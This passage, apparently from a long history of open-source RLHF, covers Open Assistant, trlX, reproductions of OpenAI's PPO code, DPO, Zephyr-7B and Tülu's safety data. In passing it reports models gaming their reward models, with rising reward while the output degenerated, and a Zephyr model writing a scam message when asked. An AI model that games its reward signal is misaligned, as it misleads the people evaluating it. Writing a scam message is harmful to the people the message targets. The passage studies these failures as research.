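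At least three volunteers ranked the replies to each prompt, and the software merged their rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. For each pair of replies, the method counts how many people prefer one to the other. It then accepts these results from strongest to weakest, skipping any that contradicts those already accepted. Suppose nine people rank replies A, B and C. Four rank them ABC, three BCA and two CAB. B beats C by seven votes to two, A beats B by six to three, and C beats A by five to four, so the three results can't all fit in one ranking. The method accepts the first two, drops the third and returns ABC. With only two replies, the method is the same as a majority vote.

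Volunteers liked writing prompts so much that the organisers had to hold a lottery to choose which prompts to continue. They awarded points and ran leaderboards to draw people to the harder job of answering. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which ranked users by the complaints against them. Volunteers who pasted in answers from ChatGPT were a particular problem. The organisers banned those they caught and searched for phrases such as "as a large language model", but acknowledged that some machine-written text had probably got through.

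The many contributors were not very varied. In a survey of 270 of them, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. A small number of heavy users wrote a large share of the messages. Under the guidelines, volunteers playing the assistant were supposed to warn about dangers instead of refusing whole categories of request, and prompt writers were supposed to avoid requests that could only end in refusal. This made the dataset a poor source of examples for teaching a model to refuse. Kilcher and colleagues recommended their models for academic research only.

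### What RLHF added to the Open Assistant models

Open Assistant's developers used trlX for their PPO runs. The table compares ChatGPT with their SFT and RLHF models, both built on the LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters.

| Model | Language tasks (average) | Elo rating, with language models as judges | OpenAI Evals | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68.03 | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
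| RLHF | 68.51 | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | not given | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

RLHF clearly helped on only one measure, Elo, where a lead of 89 points corresponds to winning about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. The programming score fell by a quarter, and the other two scores barely moved. The Elo ratings are also questionable, because one of Open Assistant's SFT models, built on the open model Falcon, beat ChatGPT with a rating of 1192 but scored only 0.09 on HumanEval.

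Kilcher and colleagues suspected that their preference data was the problem. OpenAI's labellers had ranked answers written by a model, but Open Assistant's volunteers ranked answers written by people, mainly because the organisers were already collecting those rankings for quality control. The reward model therefore learned to tell good human writing from bad, but during PPO it had to score machine writing, which has different flaws. This explanation fits OpenAI's earlier trouble with outdated labels. The developers planned to test it by ranking their own model's output but had not done so when they published, so weaknesses in their PPO training remain another possible cause.

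### What people did on the forums

Open Assistant's developers talked on Discord, and LAION told newcomers to join the server or comment on GitHub before making any major change. Carlos Santana, a Spanish-speaking science communicator, promoted the project so successfully that Spanish became one of its two dominant languages. About 40% of the survey's respondents had never contributed to an open-source project before.

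Developers debugged in public. As EleutherAI's members rushed to document GPT-NeoX-20B, Stella Biderman wrote on Discord that she wanted to murder pandas, a Python library for handling data. Sid Black replied that he was reporting her to the WWF. He added that they had built a state-of-the-art model across hundreds of GPUs, but that four members together "can't sort a list of strings". EleutherAI quotes the exchange in its history. CarperAI's developers published records of their test runs on Weights & Biases, an experiment-logging site, and linked them to the relevant GitHub discussions. One from March 2023 concerns PPO running out of GPU memory on GPT-2 medium, a model with only about 350 million parameters.

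That was the kind of problem most newcomers had, and CarperAI was not ready for them. Interest in trlX surged after ChatGPT's release, but it came from bloggers and hobbyists, not the companies the developers had in mind. Castricato remembered people asking for help with a 400-million-parameter model while he was busy training one with 40 billion.

The communities gave volunteers access to hardware that companies had donated, so volunteers did not pool their own GPUs. CoreWeave, a cloud provider, supplied the cluster for GPT-NeoX-20B. For Open Assistant, Redmond AI paid for training, and Stability AI and Hugging Face provided the computing power to run the finished models.

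Castricato also helped spread this knowledge through the Hugging Face tutorial of December 2022, which he wrote with Lambert and others. In the interview, Lambert told Castricato that he, Castricato, had provided most of the information in it. Many outsiders who first learned about RLHF from Hugging Face's blog were therefore reading what a member of a Discord community had worked out.

### How the projects ended

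By July 2023 CarperAI was a lab inside Stability AI, and together they released two models based on LLaMA and Llama 2. According to Stability AI's *Meet Stable Beluga 1 and Stable Beluga 2* (2023), they trained the models using only SFT on synthetic data, without the preference fine-tuning that CarperAI had set out to spread. Castricato left that summer, returned to EleutherAI and later founded a start-up, Synth Labs. The last change to trlX's code was on 8 January 2024, according to *Repository Issues* from Good First Issue, a directory of tasks for beginners. In July 2026 the library had 4,184 stars on GitHub. It had also needed a volunteer since February 2023 for a memory improvement that its developers had marked as suitable for a first-time contributor.

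Yannic Kilcher, Open Assistant's founder, announced the project's end in a video on 24 October 2023. According to Willison (2023), in *4th November 2023*, Kilcher said the project had achieved something because other teams had trained models on its dataset, but the work of running the servers and moderation had become too much to justify. The organisers published a final version of the dataset, oasst2. Days after the announcement, a user's question on GitHub about what data had gone into one of the reward models was still open.

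EleutherAI had run into the same difficulty earlier. In a companion piece to its history, it concluded that most contributors could not keep up research alongside a 40-hour job. The community was also teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in early 2023 and began to pay more than twenty of its regulars.

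### Whether the volunteers made a difference

Both projects failed to match ChatGPT, and others quickly overtook them. Vicuna came out before Open Assistant's dataset and cost only a few hundred dollars to train, because it used answers ChatGPT had already written. Three months after the dataset, Meta released its Llama 2 chat models, trained with a million comparisons, about 140 times as many as Stability AI had taken from Open Assistant. Anyone who wanted a good open assistant in the summer of 2023 would have had one without the volunteers' work.

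Anyone could download Open Assistant's conversations, inspect them and train on them under a permissive licence, whereas Meta kept its comparisons private. People wrote most of the conversations, while the answers used to train Vicuna came from ChatGPT. The dataset stayed in use longer than any model trained on it. TrlX's code became outdated sooner because hobbyists moved to DPO and TRL regained its lead. By then, Havrilla and colleagues had published what they believed were the first open replications of OpenAI's summarisation work and Anthropic's helpful assistant, along with the models and settings.

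Such communities also gave people a way into the field, and EleutherAI's still does. EleutherAI says the idea for its Summer of Open AI Research came from a conversation in its server's off-topic channel about the many newcomers, often with no research experience, who wanted to help. Members ran the first programme in August 2025 without a budget and were organising a second in 2026.

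## Reproducing OpenAI's early feedback training, and the teaching that followed

Open Assistant's developers could not tell whether weak preference data or a fault in their PPO training had held their models back. Many others outside OpenAI had the same trouble diagnosing failed runs, because they had no working example to compare against and OpenAI's papers left out most of the small choices needed to write a working program. In 2023 and 2024, researchers at Hugging Face and at Fudan University in Shanghai worked out many of these choices and published them.

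The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but cannot fully put into words. In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins applied the idea to laboratory work by studying groups trying to build a new type of laser. No group succeeded using published articles alone, and all the successful ones had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. OpenAI's unpublished know-how was probably a mixture of judgement that comes with experience and details in old code that hardly anyone had read closely.

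### Getting the 2019 code to run

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) is a checklist drawn from OpenAI's first public RLHF code, the repository Gwern had struggled with. Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and TRL's founder, Leandro von Werra, rewrote the program in PyTorch. They trained models with both versions on OpenAI's two style tasks, continuing a text in a positive tone or with vivid description. The learning curves, which track measures such as reward during training, were nearly identical.

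For this comparison they had to run the original program, which was difficult by 2023. Part of OpenAI's training text had disappeared or become corrupted, so they substituted similar datasets. The program splits each large batch across eight GPUs and cannot process it in smaller pieces, so it runs out of memory on a single GPU. That may also be why Gwern's single-GPU runs failed. Eight newer A100 GPUs did not work because the program's old version of TensorFlow is incompatible with the software A100s need. Eight V100s with 16 gigabytes each ran out of memory, so they needed eight with 32 gigabytes each, which only Amazon rented out, at $31.21 an hour.

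The matching curves are good evidence that the list leaves out nothing important for these two tasks, but not that every item matters, since the team tested only a few separately. One item is the full-stop rule that had ruined Gwern's folk tunes. Anyone starting in late 2023 could read about the rule before collecting any ratings.

### From one score to a reward for every token

The RLHF objective, as written, takes one score for a whole answer and subtracts one KL penalty. OpenAI's code instead subtracts a penalty at each token and adds the reward model's score at the last token. Hugging Face illustrates this with the phrase "usually, he would", where "usually" is the prompt and the comma, "he" and "would" are the three tokens of the model's answer.

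Suppose that after one update the logarithms of the three tokens' probabilities have changed by −0.3315, −0.0426 and 0.6351 compared with the frozen reference model. The comma is now 0.72 times as likely as before and "would" 1.9 times as likely. With β at 0.15, OpenAI's starting value for these tasks, and a score of 0.4, the rewards are:

- comma: −0.15 × (−0.3315) = 0.050
- "he": −0.15 × (−0.0426) = 0.006
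- "would": 0.4 − 0.15 × 0.6351 = 0.305

The per-token rewards add up to 0.361, the same total as subtracting a single penalty for the whole answer from the score. Splitting the penalty by token lets the training algorithm apply it to the tokens that caused the drift.

Hugging Face's text omits the minus sign from this formula. A reader who copied it would get −0.050, −0.006 and 0.495, and would reward the model for moving away from the reference. The error is probably only in the text, since a program containing it would not have matched OpenAI's curves. OpenAI's 2019 bug flipped this same sign, along with the sign of the reward. Such mistakes are a good reason to read a checklist like this alongside the code.

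OpenAI's program also adjusts β during training. On these tasks, it raises β when the divergence is above a target of 6 and lowers β when the divergence is below it. β can change by at most 1% for every 500 answers.

PPO next works out each token's advantage, which is how much better things went than the value model had forecast. If r is a token's reward and V the forecast of all reward still to come, the calculation runs backwards from the end of the answer:

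A_t = r_t + V_{t+1} − V_t + 0.95 × A_{t+1}.

After the last token, V and A are both zero. If the value model had forecast 0.2 at every token, the advantages would be 0.15 for the comma, 0.11 for "he" and 0.10 for "would". The program then "whitens" the advantages, subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. If a batch contained only these three tokens, they would become 1.4, −0.7 and −0.7. Training would make "he" and "would" less likely, although both had beaten the forecast, because they had beaten it by less than the comma did. (OpenAI's program also rescales the rewards beforehand, which this example leaves out.)

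Finally, PPO limits the size of the update. Let A be a token's advantage, and let ρ be its new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. PPO maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)A, where clip keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. For a token with an advantage of 1 whose probability has already risen by 50%, the two values are 1.5 and 1.2. PPO uses 1.2, which no longer changes with ρ, so the token stops contributing to the update. If the advantage is −1, the values are −1.5 and −1.2. PPO uses −1.5, which still changes with ρ, so training can still lower the probability.

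This only works if ρ is exactly 1 before the first update. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, would make an unchanged model give the same token two different probabilities, so OpenAI turned it off. When computing probabilities, the program also has to apply the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. When Hugging Face's team skipped this step in an informal test, the divergence rose too fast and performance got worse.

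### A constant in the Adam optimiser

The most surprising difference was in Adam. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient (the direction and strength of the change that training calls for) and one of the gradient's square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights with small and large gradients move at similar speeds. It also adds a small constant, ε, to the divisor to keep it away from zero.

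Both averages start at zero, so they are too low at first and Adam corrects for this. PyTorch and TensorFlow apply the correction at different points. As a result, the same setting for ε gives PyTorch an effective constant of

ε × √(1 − 0.999^t)

at step t, while TensorFlow uses ε itself. PyTorch's constant is about 32 times smaller at step 1, three times smaller at step 100 and nearly the same by step 1,000. Take a weight whose gradient is 0.00001, equal to ε. In the first step PyTorch moves it by half the learning rate, and TensorFlow by 3%.

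To measure the effect, Hugging Face's team recorded the prompts, answers and rewards from OpenAI's program and fed them into its own program. The table compares the results after the first two passes of training.

| | OpenAI's TensorFlow program | Copy with PyTorch's Adam | Copy with TensorFlow-style Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated KL divergence | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of tokens clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
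| Largest ratio ρ | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |

PyTorch's version produced about six times as much divergence and 4.4 times as much clipping. This made little difference to the smallest GPT-2 model. With GPT-2 XL, the largest, the divergence spiked and reached 17.5 in one run.

Nobody could have found this difference by reading OpenAI's paper or by comparing settings, because the value of ε was the same. But it may matter more for matching OpenAI's curves than for training a good model. A second reproduction, led by Huang and published in 2024, listed an ordinary variant of Adam with the same ε among its settings, and training mostly went well.

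### A failure on summaries, then a second attempt

The first reproduction left out summarisation, the harder task in OpenAI's 2019 work, after a trial at Hugging Face. The GPUs were busy only about 30% of the time, and a run took almost four days, which would cost nearly $3,000 at Amazon's price. OpenAI's model had become a "smart copier" that assembled summaries from well-chosen sentences of the original text. The reward for Hugging Face's model rose too, but its summaries were poor. The team concluded that the model had overfitted and called the training brittle.

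In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues used newer models to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 study of summarizing Reddit posts, for which people had written their own short summaries under the label "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Summaries are short, which makes training faster, and they are easier to judge than a general assistant's answers. The team used EleutherAI's open Pythia base models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They repeated supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO with four random seeds at each size and released all 36 models. They used one learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good one separately at each stage.

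They list 25 details, several of which concern the special token that marks the end of a text. A reward model learns to score an answer only at this token, so its scores elsewhere mean little. In one example, the score was −4.87 at the first token of a summary and 0.65 at the end. If a summary never ends, PPO has no valid score to learn from, so the team gave such summaries a score of −1. They also warn against the common practice of using the end token to pad short texts to equal length. Because the training code ignores padding, it then ignores the real end tokens too, and the model never learns to stop.

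Huang and colleagues had to infer some of the details. OpenAI had trained on a million summaries written by the model, but the dataset had only 116,722 posts, so they made an "educated guess" that OpenAI had gone through it more than eight times. They inferred the −1 rule from OpenAI's earlier code and from its released model, whose summaries always ended properly.

Larger models performed better, as they had for OpenAI. With GPT-3.5 as judge, the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries were preferred to the human ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. Huang and colleagues do not report that their 1-billion-parameter model, the closest in size, also beat it, so the comparison does not show that their training was better than OpenAI's. GPT-3.5 also tended to favour longer summaries, and PPO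 had made the models' summaries longer. When the team compared summaries of similar length, PPO still beat supervised fine-tuning.

Two of the smallest models' runs failed even as their reward kept rising. Their divergence from the starting model reached about 50 and 85. With β at 0.05, the larger divergence carried a penalty of 4.25 points, but the reward model's scores were high enough to outweigh it. These models had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia", and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. The small reward models were part of the problem, since they agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 77% for the largest. Training a single small model with the same code could easily have misled someone about whether the recipe worked.

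### What Fudan's researchers learned about stable training

Researchers at Fudan and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had run into the same kind of failure in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023). They trained 7-billion-parameter models in Chinese and English. With plain PPO, the reward rose and the training loss settled smoothly, but human and GPT-4 judges did not rate the answers as better. The model had learned patterns that the reward model scored too highly, a failure the researchers called pattern collapse.

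They recommended watching other numbers instead. Collapsing models drifted further from their starting point, wrote longer answers and had lower perplexity, meaning they were more certain of each next word. These signs helped the team catch serious failures early, but the team could not use them to judge which of two healthy models was better.

The team then tried many of the known tricks for PPO and combined the ones that worked into a version called PPO-max, which kept training stable for 10,000 steps. These tricks include normalising and clipping the rewards, training the value model before PPO begins, and mixing in some ordinary text prediction. Zheng and colleagues thought the key was to limit how far the model could drift, and that the per-token KL penalty was the best way to do this.

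On English prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, human judges preferred the PPO-max model 62% of the time and the supervised model 5%, and called the rest ties. The gap was much smaller on ordinary requests for help, at 44% to 30%. The models still trailed ChatGPT on harmful prompts, though the English model's losses fell from 45% to 24% with GPT-4 as judge. The team also wrote that their models' answers could "hit people's souls directly", but did not measure this.

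Some of this advice conflicts with what others had published. TrlX's developers recommended dividing rewards by a running estimate of their spread, but Zheng and colleagues at Fudan saw much the same training with and without it. Anthropic had used a very small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, and noticed little effect, whereas the Fudan team found a coefficient of 0.05 critical. Huang and colleagues start the value model from the reward model because they expect this to help early training, but the Fudan team got similar results starting from the supervised model. These groups used different models, data and reward models, so each may be right about its own setup. A newcomer can't tell from the papers which setup theirs resembles, so they have to test the options themselves.

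The Fudan team found that its reward model was about as accurate after a fifth of its training as after a full pass over the data, but PPO worked poorly when the team started from the early version. Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, was therefore not enough to judge whether the model was ready for PPO.

### From blog posts to a textbook

Most newcomers first learned about RLHF from introductions such as Hugging Face's post of December 2022. In spring 2023, bloggers published longer explainers with the formulas for each stage. That July, Lambert, the Hugging Face post's first author, co-taught a tutorial at ICML, a large machine learning conference. This material explained what a reward model is and why the KL penalty exists, but it rarely covered details such as padding or ε, which were left to the checklists.

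Lambert began a more complete account, a textbook, in May 2024, when he bought a web address for it. In Interconnects' *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)*, he recalls wanting to document methods he couldn't find explained online. He had been training open models for a living, and in Manning's *The RLHF Book* he told early buyers that he was "consistently shocked" by how little was public, down to basic definitions of common algorithms. Before the book was finished, anyone could read the drafts on its website and suggest corrections on GitHub.

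Lambert thanks Huang, the checklists' lead author, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the development of PPO, among others, for direct help with the book. Its chapter on reinforcement learning includes worked code for PPO and GRPO. Lambert has since added a code library, a Discord server, sample outputs from models at different stages of training, and free lectures on YouTube. In Interconnects' *What I've been building*, he says the aim is to take people from beginner to expert, though he warns that the book is not quite entry-level.

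The publisher Manning lists the print edition of Lambert's book, at 312 pages, for July 2026. There is little evidence of how many people have read the book. According to ecosyste.ms, its GitHub repository had 1,488 stars and 134 copies made by other users in February 2026. TRL had about twelve times as many stars that spring, but people can read the book on its website without visiting GitHub. Volunteers have translated it into Chinese, which suggests that it has committed readers, though not necessarily many.

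### What readers still had to learn by doing

Facts about code spread best. One sentence can describe the end marker, the sign of the penalty or the position of ε, and a reader can check each by running a program. Once a library includes these details, its users don't need to read about them. Huang, a listed author of TRL, was well placed to add them there. Such knowledge becomes outdated along with the method, although GRPO uses the same clipped ratio as PPO and still needs correct probabilities.

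Good settings are harder to pass on because they depend on the model and the data. Lambert writes that no book can give an exact recipe for a specific need. For a new base model, he recommends trying ten learning rates over a wide range, then searching again around the best and repeating the most promising settings with several seeds. This advice is easy to understand, but following it takes many training runs, which a reader may not be able to afford.

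Lambert estimates that developing a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times as much computing as the final few runs. The team behind Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, ran thousands of experiments and evaluations on 7-billion-parameter models before settling on a final version. For Olmo 3 Think, a later 32-billion-parameter model from the same institute, developers tried four learning rates for supervised fine-tuning alone. Each test used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, so the four together took almost 37,000 GPU-hours. The developers later continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs.

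Practice also teaches people to recognise a broken run. Lambert suggests evaluating many models on the same tests to learn which scores hardly move. If one of those scores suddenly drops by 10 or 20 points, something is probably wrong with the setup. Smaller changes are harder to interpret because results vary from run to run. When the Olmo 3 team tested the same model repeatedly, the standard deviation was about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A one-point gain is therefore more likely to be real on MMLU than on GPQA.

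Schulman, who then led post-training at OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that the work required "a lot of tacit knowledge and organizational knowledge". He thought this gave the leading companies some protection from competitors, since it took many skilled people and years of accumulated research. But he said a smaller group could get around this by training on the answers of someone else's model, or by using that model to judge which of two answers was better. He said providers' terms of service generally forbade this, but he expected that some smaller groups were doing it anyway, and that it let them catch up "to a large extent".

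## Zephyr-7B: a preference-tuning recipe that ran in hours

Hugging Face had already used the shortcut that Schulman described. Its Zephyr-7B, a small chat model released in October 2023, learned from conversations written by one OpenAI model and preferences recorded by another. The developers also used direct preference optimization (DPO), which a Stanford group had published that May, instead of PPO, which had caused so many failed runs. Training took a few hours on 16 GPUs, and Hugging Face released what others needed to repeat it.

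### How DPO does without a reward model

DPO has the same objective as RLHF, a high average score minus β times the drift from the reference model. Researchers already knew what the ideal policy for this objective looks like:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by an amount that grows with the answer's score. If β is 0.1 and one answer scores 0.2 points more than another, its multiplier is e², or about 7.4, times the other's. Z(x), which makes the probabilities add up to one, is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. Nobody can compute it in practice, so PPO has to approach the ideal policy by trial and error.

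Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got around this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The awkward term is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry model only the difference between two answers' scores counts, and two answers to the same prompt have the same Z(x), so the term cancels. Putting what remains into the usual reward-model loss gives

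loss = −log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ),

where y_w is the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one. This is the formula for training a reward model, with the policy's own log ratios in place of the scores.

At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both log ratios are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training then raises the chosen answer's log ratio to +2, making it 7.4 times as likely as before, and lowers the rejected answer's to −1, making it about a third as likely. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, and the loss falls to 0.554.

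Each update is weighted by σ(−margin), so pairs that the policy already separates well have less effect. The weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.43 in this example and 0.05 at a margin of 3. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point because a smaller difference between the two log ratios produces the same margin. To reach a margin of 3, the log ratios must differ by 30 when β is 0.1, but by only 3 when β is 1.

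DPO removes PPO's reward model, value model and slow step of generating answers during training. It also removes the per-token rewards, advantages and clipping, along with most of the details in Huang's checklists. The trainer can calculate the reference model's probabilities once, in advance, and then remove that model from memory.

The first evidence for DPO came from models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. People who compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's chose DPO's 58% of the time. The summarisation models started from one that CarperAI had fine-tuned with trlX. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues tried a public PPO model from trlX's examples but could not get it to beat an untuned base model, so their dialogue results include no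 working PPO system.

### Conversations and preferences from OpenAI's models

In *ZEPHYR*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) built their model on Mistral 7B, then the strongest open base model of its size. They followed the same stages as InstructGPT but used language models instead of people at each one.

The Zephyr team used UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo, for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on all of it made capitalisation mistakes and began answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalisation, filtered out unhelpful replies and kept about 200,000 conversations.

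The preferences came from UltraFeedback, a dataset that Ganqu Cui and colleagues had just released. It has 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four language models, and GPT-4 rated every answer on criteria such as honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. Zephyr's developers used the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen one. They picked the rejected one at random from the other three, because always using the worst would have made the two answers too easy to tell apart.

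Training used TRL, and each run typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $64 to $128. This excludes the cost of having GPT-4 rate about 256,000 answers, which UltraFeedback's creators had already paid before making the ratings public for others to use for free.

### Zephyr's scores, and GPT-4 as judge

The main test was MT-Bench, in which a model answers 80 questions and one follow-up to each. GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. In the second test, AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of an older OpenAI model.

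| Model | Parameters | Preference training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7B | DPO, AI labels | 7.34 | 90.6% |
| Xwin-LM | 7B | PPO, AI labels | 6.19 | 87.8% |
| Llama 2-Chat | 70B | RLHF, human labels | 6.86 | 92.7% |
| WizardLM | 70B | none | 7.71 | not given |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not public | RLHF | 7.94 | 89.4% |
| GPT-4 | not public | RLHF | 8.99 | 95.3% |

Zephyr beat Llama 2-Chat on MT-Bench, a Meta model ten times its size for which Meta had collected over a million human comparisons. But GPT-4 both chose the answers that Zephyr learned to prefer and graded the benchmark. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is known to favour long answers that may be wrong, as well as models trained on its output. Llama 2-Chat had learned from human preferences, so it did not have that advantage.

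Zephyr's results on tests with fixed answers were more mixed. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Zephyr scored 61.4 and Llama 2-Chat 69.8. Zephyr did better on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 57.4 to 44.9, but UltraFeedback originally contained questions from that test, so the result may be inflated. The developers also found Zephyr much worse than the commercial models at mathematics and programming. In one of their hand-picked examples, about a company that spends $8,000 and then halves its spending each year, the DPO model correctly gave a total of $12,000 for two years but gave the same total for three years, when the answer is $14,000.

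The developers also trained Mistral 7B in four ways to see what each stage contributed, with one pass over the data per stage.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

DPO alone failed because the model never learned the chat format and filled its answers with the markers that separate speakers. Training the model to imitate the best answers, instead of comparing them with worse ones, lowered its scores on both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Tunstall and colleagues report a large gain from DPO on both tests, but the AlpacaEval score rose by less than half a point, with a standard error of more than one point. The evidence for DPO's contribution therefore comes mostly from MT-Bench.

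### The Alignment Handbook

Hugging Face published Zephyr's code, full settings and tutorials in its Alignment Handbook repository, and put the filtered datasets and the models on its website. Anyone could download the base model, data and code for free, none of which had been available to people trying to reproduce InstructGPT. The dataset included GPT-4's ratings, so repeating the run didn't require labellers or an OpenAI account.

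Zephyr's settings saved newcomers much of the searching that makes post-training expensive. Its DPO stage used a β of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.0000005, batches of 32 pairs and three passes over the data. The number of passes would have been hard to guess, because the model already ranked the training pairs almost perfectly after one. That is normally a sign of overfitting and a reason to stop, but further passes improved its chat scores. They helped only if SFT had lasted a single pass, and made the model worse after longer SFT. The paper's formula for the reward also lacks a logarithm, though the loss that follows is correct, so the code was once again safer to follow than the paper.

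The Allen Institute for AI soon used the same learning rate, β, warm-up and number of training passes as Zephyr-7B to train a chat version of its first open model, described in *OLMo* (2024). It took these settings from Tülu 2, its own earlier recipe.

### A recipe for helpfulness

Tunstall and colleagues wanted the model to do what users intended. They called it an important caveat that they had not considered whether the model gave harmful answers or illegal advice. They left safety to future work because suitable synthetic data was harder to assemble.

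In an example in the Zephyr paper's appendix, the model wrote a scam text message when asked, both before and after DPO. The DPO version offered a free iPhone in return for bank details, then added a disclaimer that the message was for educational purposes. The developers thought that adding examples of attempts to provoke bad behaviour to the training data would probably help.

UltraFeedback did little to train the model to refuse requests. A refusal might score well for honesty, but it would usually score lower for helpfulness and following instructions, and none of the criteria Tunstall and colleagues name concerns harm. Anthropic's public dataset, by contrast, included separate comparisons for harmlessness. OpenAI and Anthropic had used preference training partly to make models safer, but outsiders copied the method from Zephyr as a way to make models more helpful, and had to add refusals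 themselves if they wanted them.

### Tülu 2 and the choice of preference data

The Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, took up the recipe within weeks. It applied DPO to Tülu 2, a family of Llama 2 models with public weights and data, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters. Zephyr's developers had left open whether their method would work at that size. The largest Tülu 2 model did very well on AlpacaEval and on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models.

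*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) then compared 14 public preference datasets by running DPO with each on the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 and averaging scores over 11 benchmarks. The supervised model scored 56.8 before DPO. UltraFeedback raised this to 61.0, the best result, while Anthropic's human comparisons raised it to 58.1 with more than twice as many pairs as UltraFeedback. The 61.0 score came from averaging GPT-4's separate ratings for each quality, and using its single overall rating instead gave 60.3.

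Most of the improvement was in truthfulness and following instructions. Knowledge hardly changed with any dataset, so preference training seems to affect how a model answers more than its knowledge. Some of the instruction-following tests again used an AI judge, which may have favoured AI-written labels.

The choice of data also had a large effect on safety. The supervised model scored 91.8 on the safety tests. Training it on UltraFeedback left the score almost unchanged at 91.9, but training it on votes collected by Chatbot Arena in 2024 cut the score to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues concluded that the site's volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. DPO trains a model to follow whatever preferences are in the data, so a developer can unintentionally undo much of the model's safety training.

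### Tülu 3 and its safety data

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) described a much larger recipe for Llama 3.1, published with the data, code, intermediate models and failed experiments. The 8-billion-parameter version went through SFT on about 939,000 prompts, DPO on 271,409 pairs, and finally reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks. DPO took ten hours on eight H100 GPUs for this version and 19 hours on 64 H100s for the 70-billion-parameter one.

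Tülu 3's team made its preference data with an updated version of UltraFeedback's method. Several models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers. Including answers from Tülu 3's own supervised model improved the results. This fits the suspicion of Open Assistant's developers that their reward model suffered from having seen only human writing. Labels from the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B worked about as well as GPT-4o's, with average scores of 57.2 and 57.3 in a test on 10,000 prompts.

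Lambert and colleagues also changed the loss by dividing each answer's log ratio by its number of tokens. Ordinary DPO can favour long answers because their log ratios build up over more tokens. In an early test on UltraFeedback, the supervised model scored 55.7 before DPO, 55.2 after ordinary DPO and 57.3 after the length-normalised version.

Unlike Zephyr's developers, the Tülu 3 team made safety one of its target skills. Its SFT data included about 111,000 safety prompts, or 12% of the total, from three sources:

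- WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix supplied 50,000 prompts each, including direct harmful requests and attempts to trick the model into answering them.
- CoCoNot supplied 10,983 requests that a model should not simply carry out, such as unsafe, incomplete or unanswerable ones. It also had harmless requests that resembled them, to discourage needless refusals.

The team trained the 8-billion-parameter model with and without this data to measure its effect. Adding refusals to the open recipe raised the model's average on six safety tests from 74.7 to 93.1 and left most other skills about the same. The safety scores may be somewhat too high, because the team reserved unseen tests for every other skill but not for safety.

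Later training reversed some of the gain.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

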